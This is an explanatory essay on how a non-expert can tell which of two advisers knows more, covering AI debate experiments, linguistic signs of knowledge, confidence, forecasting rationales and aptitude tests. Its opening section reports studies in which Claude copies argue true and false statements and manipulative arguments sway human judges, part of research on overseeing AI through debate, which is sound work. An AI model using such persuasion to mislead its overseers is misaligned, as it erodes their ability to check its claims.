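Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each question they wrote a true statement and a plausible false one. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The researchers recruited judges online and collected 507 human responses across five experiments. Each judge saw only one debate or adviser.

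| Format | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they started below chance, so even a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised the share to about 50%. The debates did inform people, since 19 judges switched to the right answer and only 4 switched away from it. If everyone had been guessing, about half of the 38 judges who started out right would have switched away. But 53 right answers out of 92 is not far above chance, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

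With the single adviser, 16 of 80 judges moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it.

The researchers also combined the answers of three judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve their accuracy. Of those who did, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

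Results were mixed when AI models acted as the judges. Many of them already knew the answers, so they had less to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse (85.3% to 78.9%), though that drop may be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge who watches two better-informed parties debate can apparently end up less accurate than if she had kept her first answer.

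### How sure the judge feels, and how experienced she is

After watching Ana and Ben argue, the owner may feel quite sure who was right, but people in both studies became more confident after listening, even when they heard only one side. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after they heard a single adviser, although slightly fewer of them were right. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. Feeling much surer after listening to one fluent person is therefore no sign of having learned anything.

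A judge's confidence after a debate is some guide to whether they are right. When Carro and colleagues pooled their human judgements, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Judges who gave at least 85 were still overconfident, since they were right only 75% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. The judges' final answers had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so judges who heard a single adviser would have scored better by doing that. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21, better than the judges who watched debates.

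Judges who were more confident beforehand were not more accurate either. After a debate, those who began with a confidence of 40 or less were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who began above 70. One reason may be that people with weak opinions are more willing to listen. Carro and colleagues also found that people who began less confident gained about four points more from the debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

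Judges also respond to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative arguments shifted judges' choices by about nine percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong.

Judges and lawyers watch experts argue for a living, but this doesn't seem to help them much in spotting flawed research. Kovera and a colleague showed real judges the planned testimony of a psychologist in a sexual harassment case, and varied whether her study was sound, for example by leaving out the control group. The judges were no less willing to admit the testimony when the study was flawed. Lawyers who saw the same materials did no better. Whichever version they had read, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of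 the flawed ones.

These judges and lawyers had long experience of arguments, but most had no training in research methods, which would have let them spot a missing control group. The owner's thirty years in the import business probably prepare her better to judge Ana and Ben than thirty years on the bench would prepare someone to judge a rat study, because Ana and Ben argue partly about her own trade. None of the experiments here tested anyone in her position.

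### Why a tariff is harder to debate than Concorde

One of Carro and colleagues' questions was about American policy towards supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could see the flaw in that reply without knowing anything about aviation policy.

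As this illustrates, the questions in these experiments commonly have answers that somebody has already written down, so a false statement sooner or later contradicts a fact that the honest debater can bring up. In the reading experiments, debaters could also quote the text, and the judge could trust that the quotes were genuine. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge didn't have, and less when it has to change what she already believes.

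Ana and Ben can also quote the minister's speech or the tariff law, and the owner can check the quotes. But checking the speech only confirms what the minister said. The owner can't look up whether the tariff will come in, and most of the disagreement is over how much a speech like that should count.

There may not be a right side to pick. In the AI experiments, one statement was true and the other false. Here, Ana says 70% and Ben says 40%. If the real chance in January is 55%, both are off by 15 points. One of them could still have better arguments, for example if Ana has noticed a court case that Ben missed, but picking that person would not give the owner a more accurate forecast.

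Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the AI experiments, the researchers made sure of this by choosing a strong model and unfamiliar questions. The owner is still trying to find out whether it is true of the two analysts, who are a year out of university. If neither of them forecasts tariffs better than she does, their debate can still bring up facts she hadn't heard, but she shouldn't expect the gains seen in the experiments.

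Both AI debaters were also copies of the same model, so neither was a better speaker or better informed than the other. The experiments are therefore a fair test of whether the *true answer* tends to win. Goldman's layperson instead wants to know whether the *more knowledgeable person* tends to win, and the mock trial about the rat studies is the better comparison for that question. Its experts differed in the quality of their evidence, as real experts do, and 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict.

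## Can an outsider tell who knows more from how they explain things?

Most advisers send a memo or talk for ten minutes, and never debate anyone in front of the person they advise. Suppose Ana and Ben each give the owner one page on the tariff. She can't judge the arguments, but people who know a subject may explain it differently from people who don't, and she might be able to notice the difference.

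### A dozen captions

Trivia is a good way to test this because researchers can measure how much each person knows. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) recruited 100 people online. Each person picked two subjects they felt good at from a list of 30, which included biology, video games and the World Cup, and got two more at random. In each subject they answered 30 multiple-choice questions and described 12 pictures, usually in about seven words each. To stop people looking things up, the researchers excluded anyone who kept leaving the page.

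A separate group of 160 evaluators then read two informants' descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which informant had scored higher on the questions. They were right 65% of the time after reading one description from each informant, and 74% of the time after reading twelve. Someone who saw two informants' scores on half of the questions (fifteen), and guessed that the same one would do better on the other half, would have been right only 79% of the time. So reading twelve descriptions was nearly as useful for identifying the better informant as seeing scores on fifteen questions would have been.

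People who knew more made a greater number of specific statements, which told the reader something she couldn't learn from looking at the picture ("Orlando Bloom" rather than "long hair"). Informants who got more than 90% of the questions right made 1.68 specific statements per description, and those who got less than 50% right made 0.55. The number of specific statements correlated with knowledge at 0.45, so if you compared two informants, the one who made more of them would know more 65% of the time. The number of words hardly correlated with knowledge (0.10).

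Specific statements can be false, though. One informant recognised Stephen King but credited him with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. In the statistical model that Bower and colleagues fitted to the pairs, each extra true statement multiplied the odds that its author was the better informed of the two by about 1.25. Each extra false statement barely changed the odds, multiplying them by 0.96.

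Evaluators who knew the subject treated false statements about right. Those who had scored 90% themselves were no more likely to pick an informant because he made a false statement. With evaluators who had scored only 50%, a false statement still helped him, a little less than half as much as a true one. If an informant makes five extra specific statements and all five are false, the model predicts that he knows more than his rival 45% of the time, but that the less knowledgeable evaluator will pick him 67% of the time. This example stretches the data, because only 14% of specific statements were false, and the researchers say that this limited what they could learn about fact-checking.

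Evaluators' own test scores correlated at only 0.23 with their success at telling who knew more, presumably because people who don't know the subject can also count specifics, and this works as long as hardly anyone makes things up. The informants had little reason to bluff and couldn't look anything up. Ana and Ben, however, can fill a page with names, dates and customs codes in an hour. Forecasting a tariff also takes more than knowing facts about trade.

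### Long words and long lists

In *Tell-Tale Words*, Toma and D'Angelo (2015) studied how laypeople tell doctors' online medical advice from other laypeople's. Only long words helped them. Doctors probably use longer words because they know the names of things, so word length may be a cruder sign of specificity, and it is easy to copy.

Style also affects trust in ways unrelated to who is right. According to idw, a German science news service, psychologists in Münster found that people trusted health-forum authors who wrote neutrally more than those who used many positive adjectives.

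A reader's feeling that advice has helped her is also a poor guide. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) studied a game in which players make words from a board of letters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. Of 2,085 newcomers, some got one adviser's tips after their first round and others got none. The tips helped, but the best players' tips helped no more than anyone else's.

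People who got tips from the best players nevertheless thought the tips had helped them more, though they knew nothing about the writers. Two assistants coded the advice for seven properties, including how articulate and authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the advice, and that number did not correlate with how much they improved.

The best players did write more suggestions, so a long list was a sign of a good player, but their lists weren't more useful. This matters less to the owner than it would to a trainee, because the owner wants Ana's forecast, not lessons in forecasting. But if she feels she has learned a lot from one of the two memos, that may only be because it has the longer list.

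### Sounding sure

People tend to assume that the more confident adviser is the more accurate one, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is reasonable: people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence persuades others. But some people are confident by temperament, or because they have something to sell.

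In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun used invented advisers so that they could vary confidence separately from accuracy. They had 184 people estimate the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each first guess, an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. The adviser was about 95% sure on average for some participants and about 30% sure for others. In both groups, his first five answers were either all correct or all wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

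With that feedback, confidence helped the accurate advisers, while the confident advisers who were wrong got low ratings for credibility. They deserved those ratings, because an adviser who says 95% and is right that often would miss five times in a row only about once in three million tries. One who says 30% and is right that often would do so about one time in six, so five misses are only weak evidence against him.

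Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found the same pattern with witnesses. Errors hurt the credibility of confident witnesses more, and could make a less confident witness seem more credible than a confident one.

But the owner can't find out whether Ana and Ben have been wrong before. When Sah and colleagues made feedback unavailable or charged for it in their second study, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying data on his performance. So people check a confident newcomer less than a hesitant one, although a check would do more to expose him.

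Advisers don't have to hide their doubts. In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but did not judge advisers less favorably for giving a range or a numerical probability. So Ana can say 70% without losing credibility, provided she doesn't sound unsure about the 70%. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself leaves little room for doubt.

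Confidence can be misleading in forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein list a study in which forecasters' confidence had a 0.20 correlation with larger errors. Someone who always says 95% and is right 70% of the time averages a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments come closest to the owner's problem, because forecasters often write a few sentences explaining their forecast, and the outcome later shows how accurate it was. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score tens of thousands of these explanations from 485 people recruited online for a 2019 tournament and from four seasons of the Good Judgment Project.

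Forecasters in the 2019 tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium- or long-range missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The second answer uses a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such things happen. The researchers trained a program to find answers like it, using 100 pairs of explanations, each with one that used a comparison class and one that didn't. The program learned to look for words such as "average", "last" and "year".

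They also measured two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting views, as people do after "however". Elaborative complexity means giving several reasons for the same conclusion, as people do after "moreover".

| What the explanation contains | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project | Pairwise hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 | 56–60% |
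| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 | 56–59% |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 | 54–57% |
| Length in words | 0.12 | 0.22 | 54–57% |

The middle columns give correlations with accuracy. The highest is 0.32, for using comparison classes, which means the person who uses more of them is the better forecaster in about 60% of pairs. People who wrote more about the future did slightly worse, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.21.

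The lower figures probably fit the owner's case better, because the 2019 forecasters all worked under the same conditions, as Ana and Ben do. The Good Judgment Project mixed untrained people working alone with superforecasters working in teams. In the last season the first group averaged 28 words and the second 83, and some of the correlation comes from that difference between the groups.

These figures also describe averages over at least ten explanations per person, and usually many more. In the same research, Karvetski and colleagues fitted a model that combined all their measures to tell superforecasters' explanations from those of ordinary trained teams. Given a single explanation from each group, the model would rank the superforecaster's higher 64% of the time, even when tested on the same texts it had learned from. The owner, who has one page from each analyst and no software, should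 expect to do worse.

Length accounts for much of this. In the 2019 data, word count correlated above 0.70 with comparison classes and with every measure of complexity, so longer explanations tend to score higher on all of them. Length may only reflect the writer's effort. Comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, but elaborative complexity did not.

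Hedging is a less dependable sign of accuracy. Words like "maybe" and "perhaps" went with better forecasts in 2019 (0.17) but not in the Good Judgment Project (0.03), where training made people more accurate and less tentative. Zong and colleagues, as summarised by Atanasov and Himmelstein, found that expressions of uncertainty went with higher accuracy on a public forecasting site but lower accuracy in company earnings forecasts.

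The psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts had similar results to those on dialectical complexity. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts who used more phrases like "on the other hand" were less overconfident (a correlation of about 0.37), and that those who reasoned in more complex ways were better calibrated (0.31). More famous experts were more overconfident (0.33).

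Calibration is only part of accuracy, however. If 30% of threatened tariffs come into force, an analyst who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone see which threats are more likely to be carried out. A balanced memo may mean that its author knows the limits of her knowledge, but it doesn't show how much she knows.

### What happens once people know the signs

Anyone who reads these findings can start using "however" to seem more knowledgeable. The Good Judgment Project tested something similar in its fourth season. It told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed its guidelines, which begin with comparison classes, rather than on their accuracy.

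Among trained people working alone, those under this rule wrote 62 words on average and the others wrote 46, but their accuracy was practically identical (0.00 and 0.01 standard deviations above the average forecaster). In teams, explanations averaged 73 words with the rule and 54 without it, and accuracy was 0.18 with the rule and 0.21 without it. In an analysis of all four seasons, the estimated gain in accuracy was 0.04 from the rule, 0.09 from training and 0.18 from working in a team. But for explanations of the same length, the rule increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training or teamwork did.

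So people can produce the signs on request without getting much better at what the signs are supposed to indicate. They also don't always know whether they are showing these signs. In the same season, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. The ticks had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's assessment of what they had written.

The newest of these forecasts date from 2019, before people could ask a chatbot to write the explanation. An AI system can now add a comparison class, objections and caveats to any forecast in seconds, regardless of what the forecaster knows. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers to medical questions from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably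 tell the model's answers from the doctors', and the inaccurate ones scored about as well as the doctors'. Bower and colleagues also warn that AI search engines often give fluent, detailed answers containing unsupported statements, and the less knowledgeable evaluators in their study relied on detail.

How much the signs have weakened depends on who now shows them. Suppose that 60% of better forecasters used to cite a comparison class and 40% of worse ones did. A comparison class in Ana's memo would then have raised the owner's confidence that Ana is the better of the two from 50% to 60%. If AI tools have since raised those shares to 95% and 90%, it raises her confidence only to 51%. A memo without one is now stronger evidence than before, lowering her confidence to 33% instead of 40%. These shares are invented, but as the signs spread, they plausibly change from evidence of skill to a minimum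 that only careless people fail to meet.

If the AI is right, the owner may not care whose knowledge she is buying, as with Grundmann's Max and his mathematician friend. But if Ana and Ben use the same system, their memos will look equally expert, and the owner won't be able to tell from the memos whether one knows more than the other.

A number that fits the reasons given for it is harder to get by polishing the wording. Suppose Ben's memo says that 13 of the last 20 such threats ended in a tariff, but puts the chance at 40%. He may have a good reason to go so far below 65%, but the memo should give it. If it doesn't, he may have pasted in the 13-of-20 figure without using it. The owner can notice this without knowing anything about trade politics. The software in these studies scored only wording, so the studies don't show how well this sign works.

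## Can a short test or trial stand in for years of results?

If Ana and Ben have no record, the owner can have them produce a small one. She can ask them questions whose answers she already knows, test their general reasoning, or give them a few weeks of work and watch how they do it. These methods are quicker than waiting for real forecasts to resolve, but they measure something slightly different from what she wants to know.

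### Questions she can mark the same day

The owner can't score a forecast about this tariff until June, but she can test both analysts on past tariff threats now. She could collect threats from countries and years that neither analyst has studied, describe each one as it stood at the time, and ask how likely the tariff was to take effect. She already knows the outcomes, so she can calculate the Brier scores that afternoon.

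At three minutes a case, a hundred old cases take five hours, and the owner then has about as many scored answers as a tournament season produces. Writing the cases is the hard part, because whoever writes them knows how they ended and will tend to mention the details that turned out to matter. Ana may also recognise a case, in which case the owner is testing her memory.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke published a more formal version of this idea in 1991, known as the classical method. Experts estimate a set of unknown quantities, along with some "seed questions" whose answers the tester already knows. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Asked what percentage of furniture imports came from Vietnam in some past year, Ana might answer 20, 45 and 70. These numbers divide the scale into four bands. If Ana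 judges her own uncertainty well, then over many questions the true values should fall in these bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Suppose the owner asks ten seed questions and counts where the true answers fall.

| | Below the 5% number | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

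The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a result at least this far from the expected shares by luck. To find it, you add up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands, where s is the observed share and p the expected share in each band (an empty band counts as zero), and multiply the sum by twice the number of questions. You then look up the total in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. Ana's total of 1.5 gives a score of 0.68, and Ben's total of 15.0 gives 0.002.

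Ben's ranges were much narrower than Ana's, which would have made them more useful if they had been right. Suppose the plausible answers to the furniture question run from 0 to 100, and Ben answered 40, 45 and 50. Informativeness measures how far an expert's answer is from spreading belief evenly over that range. It is the sum over the bands of p × ln(p/w), where p is the probability assigned to a band and w is the fraction of the range the band covers. Ana gets 0.37 and Ben 1.76. If these answers are typical of the two, multiplying each person's calibration and informativeness scores gives Ana 0.25 and Ben 0.003, so Ana's estimates would count about 80 times as much as Ben's. In practice the method usually ignores anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold.

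Multiplying calibration by informativeness also keeps people from getting a high score by being vague. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 to every such question has an informativeness of zero, so his combined score is zero however good his calibration.

Ten seed questions are a rough test of calibration. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the true answer only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of capturing at least nine of the ten answers.

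An ordinary knowledge quiz is easier to set but a weaker test. In the research that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, scores on political knowledge tests correlated with forecasting accuracy at between 0.10 and 0.20. In two of those samples, researchers also asked people how sure they were of their quiz answers. Overconfidence correlated with worse forecasts at 0.14 and 0.15, while quiz scores correlated with better ones at 0.11 and 0.10. The gap is small but in the direction Cooke would expect, since how well people know the limits of their knowledge seems to matter at least as much as how much they know.

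### Puzzles that have nothing to do with tariffs

The owner can buy a reasoning test with an answer key, and using it requires no cases or track record. The table gives the range of correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected and, for each one, the chance of picking the better of two people.

| Test | What people do | Correlation with accuracy | Pairwise hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | Fill in the missing number in a pattern | 0.15–0.34 | 55–61% |
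| Cognitive reflection | Solve problems whose obvious answer is wrong | 0.14–0.28 | 54–59% |
| Coherence scale | Give probabilities that have to fit together | 0.39–0.50 | 63–67% |
| Impossible questions | Decline to answer when no answer is right | 0.46 | 65% |
| Open-mindedness scale | Rate their own willingness to hear contrary evidence | 0–0.15 | 50–55% |
| Political knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.10–0.20 | 53–56% |

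Questionnaires in which people describe themselves predict performance poorly. When Atanasov and Himmelstein rebuilt the measures for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, those who called themselves conscientious were slightly less accurate (0.13), and self-rated expertise was unrelated to accuracy. Puzzles with right answers did better. Two free ones, on numeracy and cognitive reflection, together predicted accuracy as well as a set that added two commercial tests (0.28 against 0.27).

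The coherence scale is the most interesting row because a layperson can use the idea behind it without giving the test. Probabilities have to follow the same arithmetic whatever the subject. Suppose Ana says there is a 50% chance that a court will uphold the government's power to impose the tariff, a 90% chance of a tariff if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a tariff should then be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. If she has told the owner 70%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and the owner can tell without having a view on how the court will rule. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) turned this kind of check into a standard questionnaire.

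Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate, since someone who is certain of something false can be consistent about it. Both correlations in the table come from one study with only 11 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.39 for the nine-item version of the scale and 0.50 for the full 18-item version.

Impossible questions reveal who bluffs. A tester might ask which of four cities hosted the 1937 Olympic Games, when there were no Games that year. People who pick a city anyway probably also answer forecasting questions they should leave alone. However, the 0.46 is a single result, and a later, larger project found the test of little use.

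### An hour at a screen

That later project is the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which Mark Himmelstein and colleagues developed at the Forecasting Research Institute. They wanted a single test that could replace a tournament.

Most of the test is a series of short computer tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's free software for running them, *fpt-battery*, has 14, including number series, impossible questions and a coherence scale. In one task, people have five seconds to choose between two lotteries. One might have 1 gold coin among 10, and the other 36 gold coins among 400. The second has more gold coins, but the chance of drawing one is 9%, against 10% for the first. Choosing the second lottery is a sign of "denominator neglect", the habit of looking at the number of winners and forgetting the number of losers.

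Another task is a simplified version of what forecasters do with news. In one box 70% of the balls are blue, and in another 30% are. The computer draws balls from one of the boxes, putting each ball back, and people estimate the chance that it is the mostly blue box. After two blue balls the odds are 0.7² to 0.3², or 49 to 9, so the chance is 84%. In the harder version, people estimate the chance that the next ball is blue, which is 64%.

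To test whether the tasks predict forecasting skill, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed a pilot in which 170 people recruited on Facebook forecast 15 quantities and a main study in which 1,194 people forecast 36. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives the example of the 12-month change in American food prices in May 2024. People typed in five rising numbers to describe the range they expected, and their score depended on how far those numbers were from the outcome.

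The full set of tasks took 103 minutes, and scores on it correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the pilot and 0.67 in the main study, for hit rates of 75% and 73%. A 17-minute selection of the tasks correlated at 0.61 in the pilot, a hit rate of 71%. Merkle and colleagues chose that selection for how well it measured general ability on the tasks, without looking at the forecasts, so the 0.61 doesn't come from picking the tasks that happened to predict best.

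### Why 0.67 there and 0.27 elsewhere

These correlations are much stronger than the 0.27 for reasoning tests in the Good Judgment Project. A longer battery measures ability better, and these participants forecast statistics from past trends, a task more like the puzzles than guessing whether a minister will resign. Some participants in any online study also click through without reading. They would score badly on both the tasks and the forecasts, which raises the correlation. This effect would be small among the owner's analysts, who presumably read the questions.

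The biggest reason is probably that the participants differed so much from one another. People who volunteer for a political forecasting tournament and stay with it for months vary less than people who answer an advertisement, and Ana and Ben are more alike still. If the correlation is 0.67 in a mixed crowd, and the owner's applicants vary only half as much in their test scores, the usual formula gives a correlation of 0.41 among the applicants. The hit rate drops from 73% to 64%, which is still better than she could get from almost anything in their memos.

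The test is also better at screening out weak forecasters than at ranking strong ones. Most of the tasks in Merkle and colleagues' analysis gave more information about below-average forecasters than about above-average ones.

### What the 75% means

The newest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. An earlier version reported more than 60%, and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. Explaining 75% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, or a hit rate of 83%, which would make the one-hour test a better guide than 56 scored forecasts.

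Accuracy could mean the score someone gets on this test or the skill behind it, which researchers have to estimate. Setti and colleagues compare this to chess, where even Magnus Carlsen sometimes loses without becoming a worse player. To estimate skill from the test's own data, they assume that the spread of a person's errors on a question is the question's difficulty divided by e^(a × θ), where θ is the person's ability and a is how sharply the question separates good forecasters from bad ones. When a is 0.5, someone one point higher in ability makes errors that are 39% smaller on average. The researchers then estimate each person's ability as the θ that best fits all of that person's answers.

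The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzed the tournament data behind the claim that training and teamwork make people better forecasters. It estimated underlying ability and disputed the original interpretation.

The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* leaves unclear whether its 75% figure for "accuracy" refers to actual scores or underlying skill. If it refers to actual scores, it is remarkably high. Explaining 75% of the variance in scores takes a correlation of 0.87, which even a perfect test could reach only if the scores had a reliability of at least 0.75. The Good Judgment Project's half-records, at about 56 questions each, only just reached that reliability. The people in Himmelstein's study answered fewer questions, though they gave five numbers for each, which carry more information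 than one probability. If the 75% refers to underlying skill, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8, the test would explain 60% of the variance in the scores themselves. The owner would be safer treating 75% as the upper limit on how much of the variance in actual results the test could explain.

The test takes the candidate an hour, but it includes real forecasting questions, and the owner has to wait weeks for those to resolve. In January she could mark only the puzzles. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the forecasting questions make scores comparable from one sitting to another.

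According to the abstract, the top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as proven superforecasters, but only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 2 applicants in 100 are as good as superforecasters, about 25 will score in the top quarter, and only one or two of those will be that good.

### Picking the next test

Giving someone every task wastes time if the first few have already shown that they are very good or very bad. University entrance tests such as the GRE avoid this by having a computer choose each question based on earlier answers, and Merkle and colleagues applied the same method to whole tasks.

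They first estimated, for every task, how the expected score rises with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

Here θ is a person's ability in standard deviations from the average, β is how easy the task is, and α is how sharply it separates people. On a task with β = 0 and α = 2, an average person would expect to score 50% and someone half a standard deviation better 73%, so the task easily separates them. Two very able people, at 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above the average, would expect 98% and 99%, so the task is of little use for comparing them.

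The computer starts everyone on the task that is most informative about an average person. It estimates θ from the result, gives the remaining task that is most informative at that level, and estimates again. It can also rank tasks by information per minute, which moves long tests such as matrix puzzles (11 minutes) to the end.

When the researchers replayed the pilot's data this way, the order of the tests was much the same for nearly everybody. The lotteries came first, and their results alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at above 0.5. So the owner doesn't need the software. For people of any level, the recommendation for a session of ten minutes or less is roughly the lotteries and then the cognitive reflection test.

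The impossible questions ranked near the bottom for information, but this may not contradict the earlier 0.46. Merkle and colleagues measured how much each task reveals about a single general ability that all the tasks share. A task that captures something separate, such as knowing when not to answer, would score low on this measure even if it helped to predict forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that this could have happened to some of their low-scoring tasks.

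### A few weeks of real work

Suppose the owner instead gives both analysts a month's trial on live questions. Hardly any of the questions will resolve in that time, but she can watch how each analyst responds to news.

In the Good Judgment Project, people who revised their forecasts often were more accurate on a separate set of questions (a correlation of 0.32, or a 60% hit rate), while people who revised in large steps were less accurate (0.45, or 65%). For example, most news about a tariff is a speech or a leaked draft, which should move a forecast only a few points up or down. Someone who moves 30 points after each headline is either overreacting or wasn't paying attention before.

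This can be checked mathematically. If Ana's 70% is her honest best guess, she can't expect it to be higher next week, because she would already have raised it today. The squares of her revisions should therefore add up, on average, to p × (1 − p), where p is her first forecast and the last revision is the jump to 0 or 1 when the question resolves. For 70% that is 0.21. If she goes from 70% to 30%, up to 80% and back to 30%, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.66, more than three times the average expected for the whole question. One such case may be bad luck, since news sometimes reverses itself, but if it happens over a dozen questions, it is a habit. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this principle to measure excess movement, and when Atanasov and Himmelstein applied their measure to the tournament, forecasters with more excess movement did worse on other questions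 (0.30).

These habits also show up quickly, so a month is enough to learn how Ana works, though not nearly enough to learn how often she is right. How often a person revised on half of her questions correlated at 0.98 with how often she revised on the other half, compared with 0.74 for accuracy. If all questions are about equally informative, the standard formula for shortening a test implies that five questions measure someone's revising habit with a reliability of about 0.8 and her accuracy with about 0.2.

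Part of the link between frequent revision and accuracy comes from the scoring, though. The tournament averaged each forecaster's score over every day a question was open, so reacting promptly to news improved the score. Prompt reactions are useful in an adviser the owner will consult every week, but less so in one she asks only once. And if Ana learns that the owner is counting revisions, she can raise the count with trivial changes, such as moving from 70% to 71% and back.

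### What employers have found

Employers face this problem whenever they hire, and psychologists have spent decades studying which hiring methods predict how well people do the job. For a long time the standard summary was a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed the same kind of evidence and came to lower estimates of how well those methods work.

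| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | below 0.10 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as writing a forecast from a file of documents.

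The two reviews differ mainly over a correction. Employers can rate only the people they hired, who are more alike than the applicants were, so reviewers scale the observed correlations up. If staff vary two-thirds as much as applicants on a test, an observed 0.25 becomes 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, even though those employees had not been hired based on the test. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees have come through other filters that favour the same abilities, so leaving out the correction makes the numbers too low. Years of experience ranks last in both columns. With a correlation below 0.10, picking the more experienced person is right at most 53% of the time, which is a reason for the owner to give the consultant's twenty years less weight than she probably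 does.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the ones from forecasting. They measure how well a supervisor's opinion of someone can be predicted, and the reviewers have corrected them for noise in supervisors' ratings. A supervisor may also like people who interview well.

Laypeople have a further difficulty, because in most of this research the people marking the interviews and work samples knew the job. The owner can ask Ana and Ben the same ten questions about trade law and still not know which answers are good. She can judge them much better using questions that come with an answer key, or a work sample about something she can check, such as last year's shipping delays on her own routes.

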